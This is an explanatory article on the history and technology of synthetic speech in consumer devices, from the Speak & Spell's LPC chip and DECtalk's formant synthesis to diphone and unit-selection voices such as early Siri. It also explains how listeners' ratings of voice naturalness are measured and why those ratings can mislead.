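# Synthetic Voices on Consumer Devices: From Talking Toys to Generative Speech

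## What must a device do to turn text into speech?

Speech synthesis is the artificial production of human speech, and text-to-speech (TTS) is the form that starts from written text. Mass-market devices have spoken with synthetic voices since at least 1978, when Texas Instruments released the Speak & Spell, a toy that teaches spelling. Phones, smart speakers, satellite navigation units and screen readers for blind people now routinely do the same. Engineers have changed their methods several times since 1978, but a device must still turn a string of characters into a sound wave that a listener should hear as somebody reading the text.

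Some talking devices simply play back recordings of a person, such as a lift that announces its floors or a speaking clock that strings together "four", "fifteen" and "precisely". Playback sounds good because the speech is real, and it remains a sensible choice where the list of messages is short. But such a device can't read out a new street name or a friend's text message, because nobody has recorded the words. TTS can say any sentence, including one that nobody has ever spoken, and this causes most of its difficulties.

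Voice conversion and voice cloning are closely related to TTS. Voice conversion takes a sentence spoken by one person and produces it in another person's voice. Voice cloning uses a small amount of a particular person's speech to make a synthetic voice that sounds like them. The term "voice cloning" probably comes from work on synthetic voices for people with motor neurone disease, according to Simon King's *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2025). King, a professor of speech processing at the University of Edinburgh, revised the report in November 2026.

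### From characters to sound in three stages

King writes that most mature commercial systems have converged on a pipeline. A front-end works out how a person would read a text such as "I read the £1.99 book" aloud, an acoustic model turns that reading into a description of sound, and a waveform generator turns the description into sound.

The front-end first writes out in words everything that is not an ordinary word. Simple hand-written rules can reliably turn "£1.99" into "one pound ninety nine", but the reading of other strings depends on context. *Speech Synthesis* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2006), a draft textbook chapter on the classical methods, gives the example of "1750", which is read as "seventeen fifty" when it is a year, "one seven five zero" in a password and "seventeen hundred and fifty" before "dollars". Full stops are also ambiguous, since the one in "Dr." need not end a sentence,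 and "Dr." itself can mean "doctor" or "drive".

The word "read" rhymes with "seed" in the present tense and with "bed" in the past. A classical front-end labels each word with its part of speech and stores a separate pronunciation for each label, which is enough to distinguish the noun "use" from the verb. For "read", the label would also have to include the tense. The tense is unclear in "I read the £1.99 book", though a neighbouring sentence might clarify it. "Polish" is easier because the capital letter distinguishes the nationality from the furniture wax, except at the start of a sentence or in text written all in capitals.

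The device looks up the remaining words in a pronunciation dictionary and uses letter-to-sound rules or a trained model for any the dictionary lacks. In one check that Jurafsky and Martin report, a British English dictionary lacked 4.6 per cent of the 39,923 words in a sample of *Wall Street Journal* text, and about three quarters of the missing words were names.

Many front-ends also predict some of the prosody, meaning the pitch, timing and emphasis of speech. They mark where phrases begin and end, which words should stand out, and whether the pitch rises or falls at the end. "You know what I mean" is a statement if the pitch falls at the end, but a sharp rise makes it a question. The amount of detail varies by system, and Festival, a research synthesizer, is among the more detailed. Jurafsky and Martin print its output for "Do you really want to see all of it?", which lists 22 speech sounds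 with a duration for each, from 41 milliseconds for the "t" of "want" to 220 for the "t" of "it", and a pitch curve for the whole sentence.

Front-end errors usually affect only a word or two, and they are easy to hear. King lists "Wed 1st" spoken as "wed first", "Polish" spoken as "polish", and mangled names such as "Buccleuch", which is not pronounced as it is spelled. These errors have become more common in some recent systems because their developers have reduced the front-end to rudimentary text processing and left the rest to machine learning. The result is what researchers call "silly errors", which the older methods would never have made.

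The front-end produces a sequence of symbols without timing. The acoustic model then determines how long each sound lasts and how the pitch and the balance of low and high frequencies change from one instant to the next. In the rule-based synthesizers of the 1980s, the settings typically changed every few milliseconds, as Timothy Bunnell explains in Acoustics Today (2022). Many current systems instead use a mel spectrogram, which shows how much energy the speech has in each frequency range over time. The most recent ones use audio tokens, which are discrete codes that a language model can predict the same way it predicts text.

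The halfway stage is there mostly to shorten the sequence that the acoustic model must predict. A common format for synthetic speech has 24,000 numbers per second. *Text-to-Speech* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes an audio codec, a program that compresses sound and rebuilds it, which represents each second as 75 frames. If the sentence about the book lasts two seconds, the acoustic model has to predict 150 frames, each made up of several codes, and the next stage produces the 48,000 individual values.

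Errors in the acoustic model are subtler than a misread price and affect more of the speech. The accent may drift mid-sentence, or the emphasis may fall on the wrong word. Some words come out slurred if the training transcripts did not match the recordings, and noisy recordings can make the output noisy. Some models also skip or repeat words because they lose the alignment between text and sound.

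The waveform generator produces the wave that drives the loudspeaker. Older generators imitated the vibration of the vocal folds with a buzz and breath with a hiss, and passed either sound through a filter that imitated the throat and mouth. Others joined pieces of recordings, and current ones compute the wave with a neural network. A good generator can rebuild a real recording from measurements of it so well that ordinary listeners notice no difference. But the acoustic model's predictions always differ somewhat from measurements of real speech, which leaves faint faults across the whole signal. King holds that all synthetic speech contains these faults, whether or not they are audible.

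Almost none of the systems that researchers sometimes call "end-to-end" accept raw text, so something else must first turn "£1.99" into words. King therefore considers the label misleading, because it suggests that a single network does everything.

### One text, many readings

Even if all three stages work perfectly, the text does not determine how to say the sentence. In King's example, "I like apples," a speaker might stress "I" if other people dislike apples, "like" if someone has just denied that the speaker likes them, or "apples" if the alternative was pears. In the sentence about the £1.99 book, a speaker might stress the price to specify the cheap edition, or "read" to answer somebody who suspects that the speaker only bought it.

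One response is to produce an average reading. A model that learns from many recordings and must give a single best estimate will tend towards their average, which may be something no human would say. When a person says "I like apples", they stress one word, but the average of the three versions puts a little stress on every word. Averaging also flattens the melody of the voice and blurs its fine detail, which makes speech sound muffled or buzzy. Designers of classical systems often settled for a similarly neutral reading that ignored the context, because choosing the right stress takes knowledge of the situation, which is hard to extract from text. Jurafsky and Martin gave this in 2006 as one of the main reasons why synthetic intonation so often sounded "wooden".

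The other response is to sample. A generative model learns the range of ways in which people might say a text and draws one at random. If it has learned the range well, the result is a reading that a person could have given, with clear stress on one word. However, the same text comes out differently on each run, and occasionally a run contains an audible mistake, so a manufacturer who has checked a phrase once has not checked every version that customers will hear. A plausible reading can also be wrong for the context. A sampled "I like APPLES" sounds entirely human but stresses the wrong word for an answer to "Who likes apples?" Extra inputs, such as a label for the speaking style, can narrow the range of readings but rarely reduce it to one.

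### The families of method

Five terms recur in the history of talking devices. Formant synthesis uses rules to control an electronic model of the vocal tract's resonances, and its output contains no recorded speech. Linear predictive coding (LPC) stores each fraction of a second of speech as a few filter settings, which a chip uses to rebuild the sound. Concatenative synthesis joins pieces of one speaker's recordings. Its most successful form, unit selection, searches a large database for the pieces that fit best. Neural text-to-speech (TTS) uses neural networks to generate the sound instead of joining recorded pieces. A generative voice model is a neural model that samples one of the many ways a person could speak the text.

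The families overlap. LPC is a way of storing speech, so a toy can use it to play back fixed words, and a concatenative system can use it to store the pieces it joins.

### How listeners judge a voice

The qualities a synthetic voice needs depend on its use. An airport announcement must be understandable in a noisy hall, a company wants its telephone voice to be pleasant, and a person losing the ability to speak may want a voice that sounds like their own. Researchers therefore measure intelligibility, naturalness and similarity to a particular speaker. Acoustics Today adds expressiveness, the ability to convey through tone what the words leave open, which most tests do not measure separately.

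Intelligibility is easier to measure than naturalness or likeness to a real speaker. Listeners write down what they hear, often grammatical nonsense sentences, so that they can't guess words from context. Dall, Yamagishi and King (2014) call such measures robust, and naturalness "a less defined concept". Speech recognition software now often does the transcribing, and researchers count its mistakes. King warns that this overstates intelligibility, because modern recognisers cope well with mispronunciations that might confuse a person. To test likeness, listeners compare a sample with a recording of the real speaker, or researchers score the match with a speaker verification program, the kind used to check callers' identities.

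The standard measure of naturalness is the mean opinion score (MOS). Listeners hear samples one at a time and rate each from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent), according to *TTSDS2* (2025), a paper on evaluating synthetic speech. Researchers then average the ratings. The listeners usually get no definition of "natural" and no reference recording. In practice they judge each sample against the others they have heard, so a voice's score depends on which other voices are in the test.

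Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, measured how much a system's ratings depend on the other systems in the test. They began with an existing test of 187 systems, a few of which were recordings of people. They then ran new tests with new listeners, each time keeping roughly the better half of the systems. In the original test, no sample from the top 11 systems had received a 1, the lowest rating. When listeners heard only those 11, many samples did. One synthetic voice lost 1.28 points. The smaller test also showed 25 statistically significant differences between pairs of the top 11, compared with two in the original. Listeners used more of the scale when the range of quality was narrower, but they kept some sense of absolute quality, since high ratings still outnumbered low ones.

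Scores from separate studies differ even more. Cooper and Yamagishi point out that Tacotron 2, a neural system, scored 4.53 in its original 2018 paper, 4.20 in a 2020 study and 3.01 in a 2022 study. The listeners, sentences and training data all differed, so it is impossible to tell how much of the fall came from stronger competition. In a Japanese test in *Investigating Human-Model Discrepancies in Speech Quality Assessment via Acoustic and Prosodic Perturbations* (2026), 15 listeners gave the samples labelled "Natural" an average of only 3.49. Tacotron 2's score from 2018 is a full point higher, but the scores are not absolute, so this doesn't show that it sounded more natural than those samples.

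According to King, a MOS quoted out of context, or compared with a score from another test, "is misleading and should be ignored". Since 2007 King has led the Blizzard Challenge, the annual contest between speech synthesizers that made MOS the standard. ADAPT's *Innovative Research Sheds Light on Limitations of Popular Evaluation Metric*, a summary from an Irish research centre, describes four experiments in which King and two colleagues replicated and extended the 2013 contest. Modern systems beat the older ones, but the scores again shifted with the quality of the other voices in the test.

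As synthetic speech improves, listeners' scores also bunch near the top of the scale, and *Position* (2025), a paper on responsible evaluation of TTS, argues that this hides differences between the best systems. Some researchers therefore play listeners two versions of a sentence and ask which is better and by how much, on a scale from -3 to +3. Others present several versions side by side, with a real recording hidden among them. These methods distinguish similar systems better, but their results can't be compared across tests either. To show that a new voice sounds more natural than an old one, researchers have to play both to the same listeners in the same test.

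## Since when have consumer devices spoken?

A few machines talked before 1978, mostly for people who could not see a page or a display. Telesensory Systems, a Californian company, sold a talking calculator for blind people in the mid-1970s, and Acoustics Today's *Klatt's 'History of speech synthesis' Archive* includes a 1976 recording of Raymond Kurzweil's reading machine. The Speak & Spell reached far more people. Antic (1987), a magazine for Atari owners, called it probably the first consumer product with built-in computer-generated speech.

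Texas Instruments announced the Speak & Spell on 11 June 1978 at a trade show in Chicago. The company's press release, *TI talking learning aid sets pace for innovative CES introductions* (1978), gave a price of $50 and a delivery date of the following month. The toy pronounced one of more than 200 commonly misspelled words, and the child typed the spelling on a keyboard. It had no moving parts, unlike earlier talking toys, which used tape or small phonograph records worked by a pull-string.

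### The Speak & Spell

Richard Wiggins, a mathematician who had worked on compressing speech for military radio, had to make the toy speak. In an interview, *30 Years Later, Richard Wiggins Talks Speak & Spell Development* (Edwards, 2008), he says the method had to work on cheap chips and produce words a child could recognise out of context, which is harder than recognising them in a sentence. His group considered building words from individual speech sounds but found the quality too poor. Whole words sounded better, but storing them took memory.

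Paul Breedlove, who had the idea for the Speak & Spell, estimated that the toy needed about 256,000 bits of memory. His colleague Gene Frantz recalls in *The Speak N Spell* that read-only memory chips then held about 4,000 bits, while IEEE Spectrum's *The Consumer Electronics Hall of Fame* puts the state of the art at 16,000. The finished toy had two chips of 128 kilobits each, so the team needed both unusually large memories and a very compact way of storing speech.

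Wiggins chose LPC, which relies on the fact that a speech wave is fairly predictable over a few thousandths of a second. A weighted sum of the last ten samples gives a good guess at the next:

s[n] = a1·s[n−1] + a2·s[n−2] + … + a10·s[n−10] + e[n]

Here s[n] is the current sample and e[n] is the part the prediction misses. The ten weights describe how the throat and mouth resonate at that moment. The remainder, e[n], corresponds roughly to the sound entering the throat from below, either the pulsing of the vocal folds or a rush of air.

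A large laboratory computer analysed recordings of Hank Carr, a Dallas radio announcer, and calculated the filter settings for each short stretch of speech. Texas Instruments stored these settings and discarded the rest of the signal. As a crude substitute, the toy's chip sent either regular pulses or random noise through the filter. Much of the toy's buzzy quality comes from the pulses, which are more uniform than those of real vocal folds.

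The chip's filter had ten stages and needed twenty multiplications per sample, according to h2g2's *First Single-Chip Speech Synthesizer*, a user-written page that appears to reproduce the company's 1978 announcement. At 8,000 samples per second, that is 160,000 multiplications per second. General-purpose chips of the time were too slow, so Wiggins and the circuit designer Larry Brantingham designed one that did little besides these calculations. They also used the slowest available manufacturing process because a faster one would have cost too much for a toy.

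Texas Instruments' *TMS5110A Voice Synthesis Processor Data Manual* (1982), which covers a later version of the chip, shows how little data this took. Each second of speech has 40 frames, and a full frame has 49 bits: four for loudness, five for pitch, 39 for the ten filter settings, and one that controls whether the chip reuses the previous filter settings. The chip moves gradually from one frame to the next in steps of about three milliseconds, so the listener does not hear 40 jolts per second.

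Many frames take fewer bits. A repeated frame takes 10 bits because it has only loudness, pitch and the repeat mark. A noise frame needs only four filter settings and takes 28 bits, and a silent frame takes 4 bits. Texas Instruments prints the data for the word "ten" in full. The first two frames are noise, for the "t", and the pulses start in the third. The word lasts 15 frames, or three eighths of a second, and takes 619 bits, including the mark that ends it.

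Storing speech as plain samples would have taken far more bits. The chip outputs 8,000 eight-bit samples per second, which is 64,000 bits for one second of speech.

| | One second of speech | The word "ten" | Speech that fits in the toy's two memory chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain samples | 64,000 bits | 24,000 bits | about 4 seconds |
| LPC, every frame full | 1,960 bits | 735 bits | about 2¼ minutes |
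| LPC, typical | about 1,200 bits | 619 bits | about 3½ minutes |

*Low Cost Voice Response Systems Based on Speech Synthesis* (Wiggins, 1980) gives an average of 800 bits per word, so 200 words take up about 160,000 bits. This left room in the two chips for instructions and praise. The same chips would have held only about six words as plain samples.

Saving memory this way required more labour. The computer's analysis was rarely good enough by itself, so engineers listened to each word and adjusted its settings by hand. Wiggins says this took "incredible amounts of time" and troubled the technology for years. Because someone in Dallas had to prepare every word, the toy could not pronounce whatever a child typed.

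According to the Computer History Museum's *Speak & Spell*, hobbyists bought the toy just to take out its speech chip, which Texas Instruments did not at first sell separately. The company soon put related chips into a speech module for its home computers and sold such chips to other manufacturers. Chrysler used one for spoken warnings in its cars, and Atari used another in arcade games. In 1987, *Antic* magazine listed talking cars and talking Coke machines, and predicted that nearly every appliance would soon have a voice. Most of these products needed only a small set of stored messages.

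### Klatt, formants and DECtalk

Dennis Klatt, a speech scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), used formant synthesis to read any text aloud. This method models formants, the resonances of the vocal tract, which shift in frequency as the tongue, jaw and lips move. Listeners identify a vowel largely by its two lowest formants. In an average man's voice, these are near 270 and 2,300 hertz for the vowel in "beat" and near 730 and 1,100 hertz for the one in "father".

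Engineers had built electronic formant synthesizers by 1953, when Walter Lawrence demonstrated one in Britain and Gunnar Fant another in Sweden. Klatt published a software version in 1980. In it, each formant has a small filter whose output depends on the incoming sound and on its own last two outputs:

y[n] = A·x[n] + B·y[n−1] + C·y[n−2]

The formant's frequency and width determine A, B and C. For vowels, the program passes a buzz through five such filters in a row, which together are equivalent to a single filter that uses the previous ten samples, much like the one in the Speak & Spell. The main difference is that Texas Instruments measured the filter settings from an announcer's recordings, whereas Klatt wrote rules to calculate them for any sequence of speech sounds.

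Some of the rules describe how the formants glide from a consonant into a vowel, which is how listeners tell "bay", "day" and "gay" apart. Others set how long each sound lasts. Klatt gave every sound a typical duration and the shortest duration at which anyone can pronounce it, and the rules stretch or shrink only the part above that minimum. Suppose a vowel typically lasts 160 milliseconds and can't go below 60. If the rules for its position in the word and sentence halve the part above the minimum, the vowel lasts 60 + 0.5 × (160 − 60), or 110 milliseconds.

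MIT's complete system, MITalk, was running by 1979. Klatt then built his own version, Klattalk, which the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation turned into DECtalk. DECtalk went on sale in 1984 for about $4,000 as a box that read aloud text sent by a computer or telephone system. Its standard voice, "Perfect Paul", was modelled on Klatt's own. Changing the rules and settings produced other voices, though not always good ones. Klatt's collection of recordings, in Acoustics Today's *Klatt's 'History of speech synthesis' Archive Part A*, includes an attempt to make the male voice sound female by scaling it, followed by a separate female voice he developed in 1986.

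Formant voices did not sound human, but people could understand them. In the 1980s, John Logan, Beth Greene and David Pisoni of Indiana University compared ten synthesizers by asking listeners which of six similar words they had just heard. Listeners misidentified about half a per cent of words from a human speaker, 3 per cent from Perfect Paul and 36 per cent from the Echo, a cheap add-on for home computers. The test used isolated words, so its results are weak evidence of how tiring a voice is over a whole page. They do support Bunnell's view, in *Speech Synthesis Toward a Voice for All* (2022), that better intelligibility made TTS a mainstream commercial product in this period. People who could not speak also began to use TTS to talk to others.

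Prices fell slowly. Digital's last and smallest model, the DECtalk Express, weighed less than a pound and was meant for blind users. It still cost $1,195 in 1994, according to *The KIM-1 that sounds like Stephen* (2023), an article by a collector of old computers.

### Which synthesizer did Stephen Hawking use?

The physicist Stephen Hawking became the best-known user of a formant voice. He used a synthesizer from Speech Plus, although many accounts say it was DECtalk, a rival company's product. Jonathan Wood, the graduate assistant who looked after Hawking's equipment, gives the history in *History of Professor Hawking's voice synthesizer*.

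Hawking lost what remained of his speech in 1985, when doctors performed a tracheotomy during severe pneumonia. Late that year Walt Woltosz, whose company Words Plus made communication aids, gave him a program for choosing words on a screen and a Speech Plus card to read them out. Hawking could write 10 to 15 words a minute with the program. He also tried DECtalk and a Votrax synthesizer, but much preferred Speech Plus.

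The two products are easy to confuse because they are related. In 1976 MIT licensed its text-to-speech work, including Klatt's part, to Telesensory Systems, the maker of the talking calculator. Telesensory sold its speech technology in 1982 to the newly formed Speech Plus, which released its first synthesizer that year for $3,500. Wood writes that Hawking's voice therefore also derives from Klatt's own. Adding to the confusion, the Science Museum in London, which now holds the contents of Hawking's office, lists a case for DECtalk Express accessories among them.

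Speech Plus gave Hawking a newer card, the CallText 5010, when he visited its California offices in 1988. He disliked the new voice and asked the company to replace the card's program chips with the 1986 version. Hawking was English and the older voice had an American accent, but he kept it for the rest of his life.

By the 2010s the cards were failing and nobody made them any more. Peter Benie, a computer officer at the University of Cambridge, describes in *Professor Hawking's Voice* how several teams tried to replace them. The speech company Phonetic Arts and others trained a modern synthesizer on the card's output. Other people found the result convincing, but Hawking rejected it. Intel engineers and DECtalk's Ed Bruckert modified the DECtalk voice, but Hawking rejected that too.

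Benie's group succeeded by writing software that imitated the card's chips and ran the card's original program. One processor on the card turned the text into a phonetic form in several stages, then sent short packets of data to a second chip, which generated the sound. At first the software's speech had odd pauses and one wrong sound. The wrong sound came from a damaged copy of the program. Light can erase memory chips of that period through a small window, which nobody had covered for about 20 years. The group sent Wood the first recording on Christmas Day 2017, and Hawking later accepted the software and had it on his wheelchair. He cared more about an exact likeness than about a more natural voice.

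### Cheap voices for home computers

DECtalk cost $4,000, far more than a home computer of the early 1980s, so home users were unlikely to buy one. Some bought a plug-in box, such as those Votrax made for the TRS-80. In 1982 a small company called Don't Ask Software released a cheaper option, Software Automatic Mouth, or S.A.M. On Atari computers it cost $59.95 and needed no extra hardware. Its author, Mark Barton, had simplified formant synthesis enough for an ordinary eight-bit processor to calculate the speech as it played. A companion program, Reciter, applied letter-to-sound rules to English spelling, so S.A.M. could attempt any sentence. For words that broke the rules, users could type the phonetic symbols themselves.

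Generating speech left the processor little capacity for anything else. On the Atari, the screen normally went blank during speech because the display hardware would have interrupted the processor and distorted the sound. S.A.M. sounded harsh and was often hard to understand, but it showed that an ordinary program could produce speech.

Apple used the same approach for the launch of the Macintosh. On 24 January 1984, Steve Jobs took the computer out of a bag on stage, and it introduced itself in a synthetic voice. Barton and a colleague had written the speech software, later released as MacinTalk. The demonstration ran on a prototype with 512 kilobytes of memory, four times as much as the model on sale, because it did not fit in the smaller machine's memory. Commodore included speech software from the same developers with its Amiga computer in 1985. Listeners in the Indiana test misidentified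 about 12 per cent of the Amiga's words, which put it between DECtalk and the cheapest devices.

### Diphones

Rules can describe the steady part of a vowel fairly well, but the quick movements between sounds are harder to get right. Diphone synthesis takes those movements from recordings instead. A diphone runs from the middle of one speech sound to the middle of the next, so it contains the whole transition. To say "cat", the device joins four pieces: silence into "c", "c" into "a", "a" into "t", and "t" into silence. It joins them in the middle of the sounds because the voice changes least there.

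A language with 40 speech sounds has at most 1,600 pairs of adjacent sounds, and some never occur. One speaker can record the full set in a few days. However, each recording has a fixed pitch and length, and the sentence being synthesized usually needs different ones.

Engineers at the French telephone research centre CNET developed a widely used solution, pitch-synchronous overlap-add (PSOLA), in the late 1980s. It cuts a recording into short overlapping slices, one for each pulse of the vocal folds. Placing the slices closer together raises the pitch, and spacing them out lowers it. Repeating a slice lengthens the sound, and leaving one out shortens it. The method works well for small changes, but large ones make the voice sound processed.

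The Echo, the add-on that did badly in the Indiana test, was a diphone system from about 1982. It stored its diphones in LPC form and played them with a Texas Instruments chip. Its score shows that a voice built from recorded speech is not necessarily clear. Later diphone voices had much more memory. If 1,600 diphones last a tenth of a second each, they fill about five megabytes at 16,000 samples per second and two bytes per sample, whereas the original Macintosh had an eighth of a megabyte of memory in total.

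Apple's better synthetic voices of the 1990s needed more memory. In 1993 Apple introduced PlainTalk, which combined speech recognition with TTS, alongside two Macintosh models built for audio and video. Sami Lemmetty described its three synthesizers in a 1999 review for Helsinki University of Technology. The simplest used about 150 kilobytes of memory and ran on almost any Macintosh. A formant synthesizer used about 300 kilobytes and offered 19 voices, some of which sang. The best one joined pieces of recorded speech, used about 1.5 megabytes and needed a faster processor. Apple's customers could therefore hear the old and new methods on the same computer.

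### From the desktop to the car and the phone

Microsoft made a synthetic voice a standard part of Windows in February 2000, when it released Windows 2000 with a voice called Microsoft Sam and a basic screen reader, Narrator. The company did not present Narrator as a full replacement for the screen readers that blind people bought separately. Windows XP kept Sam, and Windows Vista replaced it in 2007 with a clearer female voice, Microsoft Anna. Apple added its own screen reader, VoiceOver, to the Macintosh in April 2005 and a new voice, Alex, in October 2007. Alex played an audible breath sound before long sentences.

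Car navigation devices needed TTS to say street names. A few dozen recordings are enough for directions such as "turn left" and "in two hundred yards", but not for the name of every street on a continent. Garmin's StreetPilot c340, a portable navigator from 2005, used TTS to announce the name of the next street. For some years TomTom, a Dutch manufacturer, offered both recorded and TTS voices on the same device. The recorded voices sounded better but could not announce street names.

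Blind people had talking mobile phones before most sighted people had any use for them. By about 2003, two programs, TALKS and Mobile Speak, could read aloud the menus and text messages on certain Nokia phones. Users bought the software separately, so ordinary owners of these phones did not have it. TALKS could use Eloquence, a formant synthesizer that was small and fast enough for these phones and stayed clear at high speaking rates.

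Apple put speech into a much smaller product in March 2009. The new iPod shuffle, a music player with no screen, spoke the title and artist of a song at the press of a button. Apple's iTunes program synthesized the announcements on the owner's computer and copied them to the player with the music, so the player only had to play them back.

The iPhone 3GS went on sale in June 2009 with a screen reader, VoiceOver, built in at no extra cost. A touchscreen has no keys to feel, so Apple changed how it responds when VoiceOver is on. A user slides a finger over the glass, hears the name of each item underneath, and taps twice to open one. Siri arrived in October 2011, more than two years after iPhones began reading their screens aloud.

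Google added TTS to Android with version 1.6 in September 2009, so any app could send the phone a sentence to speak. The synthesizer, Pico, came from the Swiss company SVOX and covered English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. Memory still limited speech on cheap devices, as it had on the Speak & Spell 31 years earlier. Google warned developers that some phones might lack the data for a language because they had so little storage.

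### The dispute over the Kindle 2

In February 2009 Amazon announced the Kindle 2, a $359 e-reader with an experimental feature that read books aloud in a male or female voice from the speech company Nuance. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, objected within days. Its executive director, Paul Aiken, told *The Wall Street Journal* that Amazon had no right to read a book out loud, because doing so was an audio right that authors sold separately.

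Roy Blount Jr., the Guild's president, set out the economic argument in *The New York Times* later that month. Audiobooks were a billion-dollar market, far larger than the market for electronic books at the time, and authors depended on the income. Blount found the Kindle's voices "quite listenable", though he granted that readers might doubt whether a machine could compete with a skilled narrator. He expected the voices to improve, citing an IBM patent for a synthetic voice that would sigh, cough for attention and say "um". He also wrote that the Guild did not want royalties from parents who read bedtime stories aloud to their children.

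Amazon replied on 27 February that the feature was legal, arguing that the device made no copy of the book, created no new work and gave no performance. Amazon, which had bought the audiobook company Audible the year before, also said the feature would bring new listeners to professionally narrated books. But it gave way and let rights holders switch the voice off for individual titles. Random House, one of the largest publishers, soon did so for its books.

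Blind readers and people with dyslexia had the most to lose from this. A coalition of disability organisations, including the National Federation of the Blind, protested outside the Guild's offices in New York in April. They pointed out that their members were willing to pay for electronic books but would now be unable to have some of them read aloud. Publishers had never recorded most books, so these readers often had no audiobook for the synthetic voice to replace.

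No court decided whether Amazon or the Guild was right about the law. The dispute also did not show that listeners would give up human narrators for the Kindle's voice, which read every kind of book in much the same tone. Blount based his case largely on a prediction about later voices, and both the Guild and the publishers who switched the feature off acted on that prediction in 2009.

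## How did the first voices of Siri and Alexa work?

Apple put Siri on the iPhone in October 2011, and Amazon launched Alexa with the Echo speaker in November 2014. Both originally spoke by joining short pieces of recordings of a real person. This method, called unit selection, builds on diphone synthesis. A diphone voice has only one recording of each pair of sounds, which the device must alter to fit each sentence. A unit selection voice has many versions of each sound, spoken in different words and at different pitches, so the device can usually find one that needs little or no change.

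No finite set of recordings can contain every sentence, but King explains that real sets are large enough in practice because a sound recorded in one context can often pass for the same sound in another. King says mainstream commercial use of TTS began with unit selection voices, which reached automated telephone menus in the late 1990s. Bunnell places its start about a decade earlier, in the era of DECtalk.

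### Recording and cutting

Andrew Hunt and Alan Black, of the ATR research laboratories near Kyoto, gave the method its standard form in *Unit Selection in a Concatenative Speech Synthesis System Using a Large Speech Database* (1996). Their system joined whole speech sounds, and each voice used between 10 and 150 minutes of one person's speech. Later commercial voices used smaller pieces, taken from tens of hours of speech.

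Apple described in 2017 how it builds a voice for Siri. It looks for an actor whose voice is pleasant, clear and suited to Siri's character, then records 10 to 20 hours of speech in a studio. The scripts range from audiobooks and navigation instructions to jokes. Speech recognition software matches each script to its recording and marks where every sound begins and ends.

A program then cuts the sounds into half-phones, or halves of single speech sounds. This lets the device join pieces either at the edge of a sound or in its steady middle, as a diphone voice does. Smaller pieces offer more places to join, but every join may cause an audible glitch. In *Unit Size in Unit Selection Speech Synthesis*, Kishore and Black compared four sizes for a Hindi voice. Syllables did best in listening tests, followed by half-phones, with whole sounds and diphones behind them.

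Finally, the program builds an index that lists each piece's sound, the sounds around it, its position in the word and sentence, and measurements such as pitch and length.

### Choosing the pieces

To say a new sentence, the device first sets a target for each position, consisting of the sound it needs and that sound's approximate pitch, length and loudness. It then compares the recorded pieces using a target cost, which measures how far a piece is from the target, and a concatenation cost, which measures how badly two successive pieces fit together.

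In Hunt and Black's system, the target cost was a weighted sum of 20 to 30 differences. Some were differences in pitch or length, and others were scored 0 or 1, depending, for example, on whether the neighbouring sound was of the right type. The concatenation cost combined the jumps in pitch, loudness and frequency balance at the join. It was zero if the two pieces were next to each other in the original recording, so the system favoured long, unbroken stretches of recorded speech.

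The device looks for the sequence with the lowest total cost:

total cost = wt × [T(u1) + T(u2) + … + T(uN)] + wc × [C(u1,u2) + C(u2,u3) + … + C(uN−1,uN)]

Here u1 to uN are the chosen pieces, T is the target cost of one piece, and C is the concatenation cost of two neighbouring pieces. The weights wt and wc control how much each kind of cost counts.

Suppose a device has to say "cat" and has two recordings of each of its three sounds. The example uses whole sounds, as Hunt and Black did, because half-phones would double the number of positions. A2 and T2 come from the same recording of the word "flat", so their join cost is zero. The costs are made up for this example, and both weights are 1.

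| Piece | Target cost | Cost of joining it to the next piece |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | 1 | 5 to A1, 2 to A2 |
| C2 | 2 | 2 to A1, 4 to A2 |
| A1 | 1 | 4 to T1, 3 to T2 |
| A2 | 3 | 4 to T1, 0 to T2 |
| T1 | 2 | – |
| T2 | 1 | – |

If the device took the piece with the lowest target cost at each position, it would say C1, A1, T2. Adding the costs from left to right gives 1 + 5 + 1 + 3 + 1 = 11. The best sequence is C1, A2, T2, which costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 0 + 1 = 7. A2 is further from the target than A1, but it joins well on both sides.

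This example has only eight sequences, so a program could add up the total for each one. A sentence of 40 half-phones with 20 candidates for each has about 10^52 possible sequences. The Viterbi search, also common in speech recognition, finds the sequence with the lowest total without trying them all. It works from left to right and, for each piece, keeps only the route to it with the lowest total.

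In the example, the lowest-cost route to A1 starts from C2 and has a total cost of 5. The lowest-cost route to A2 starts from C1 and has a total of 6. The program can drop the other two routes because the cost of continuing from A1 or A2 does not depend on what came before. At the last position, the best route to T1 goes through A1 and has a total of 11, while the best route to T2 goes through A2 and has a total of 7. The program chooses the route to T2 and traces it back to C1, which gives the sequence C1, A2, T2. A1 had the lower total after two positions, so a program that kept only the leading route would have missed this sequence. For the sentence with 40 half-phones, the search considers only 39 × 20 × 20 = 15,600 joins.

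Hunt and Black cut the work further by discarding unpromising candidates early, which had little effect on the sound. A workstation of the time could then search about 100,000 pieces almost as fast as the speech played.

Hunt and Black found the weights harder to get right. They held back some of the speaker's sentences, synthesized them from the remaining recordings, and looked for the weights that brought the result closest to the originals. These weights consistently produced better speech than weights set by hand. A higher weight on joins makes speech smoother but its pitch and timing less accurate. Hunt and Black noted that this trade-off matters less as the database grows, since more pieces satisfy both requirements.

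More recordings do not solve every problem. King (2010) points out in *A beginners' guide to statistical parametric speech synthesis* that most combinations of a sound and its context are very rare, but there are so many of them that almost any new sentence contains a few. When the database has no good match, the search still returns the best sequence it can find, and the listener may hear a jump in the middle of a word. Zen, Tokuda and Black write in *Statistical Parametric Speech Synthesis* (2009) that one bad join can ruin the listener's flow. They add that a speaker's voice changes over the many sessions needed to record a large database, so pieces from different days may not match.

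Designers can almost always avoid bad joins if the device speaks about only one subject, such as the weather, and the voice actor has recorded suitable sentences. An assistant that had to read out messages and search results could not be limited to one subject.

### The people behind the voices

Siri's first voices came from the speech company Nuance, according to King. Two years after the launch, Apple had not officially acknowledged that Siri used Nuance's technology, as Engadget's *How Siri gained its voice* (2013) noted.

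Susan Bennett, a voice actor from Atlanta, recorded Siri's first American voice in July 2005 for ScanSoft, a company that soon merged with Nuance and took its name. In The Hustle's *A Q+A with Susan Bennett, the original voice of Siri*, she describes reading for four hours a day, five days a week, for a month, or roughly 80 hours. Many of the sentences, such as "Cow hoist in the tub hut today", made no sense because ScanSoft wanted them only for their sounds. In another series, a single vowel changed from one sentence to the next. Bennett had to keep the same pitch, tone and pace throughout.

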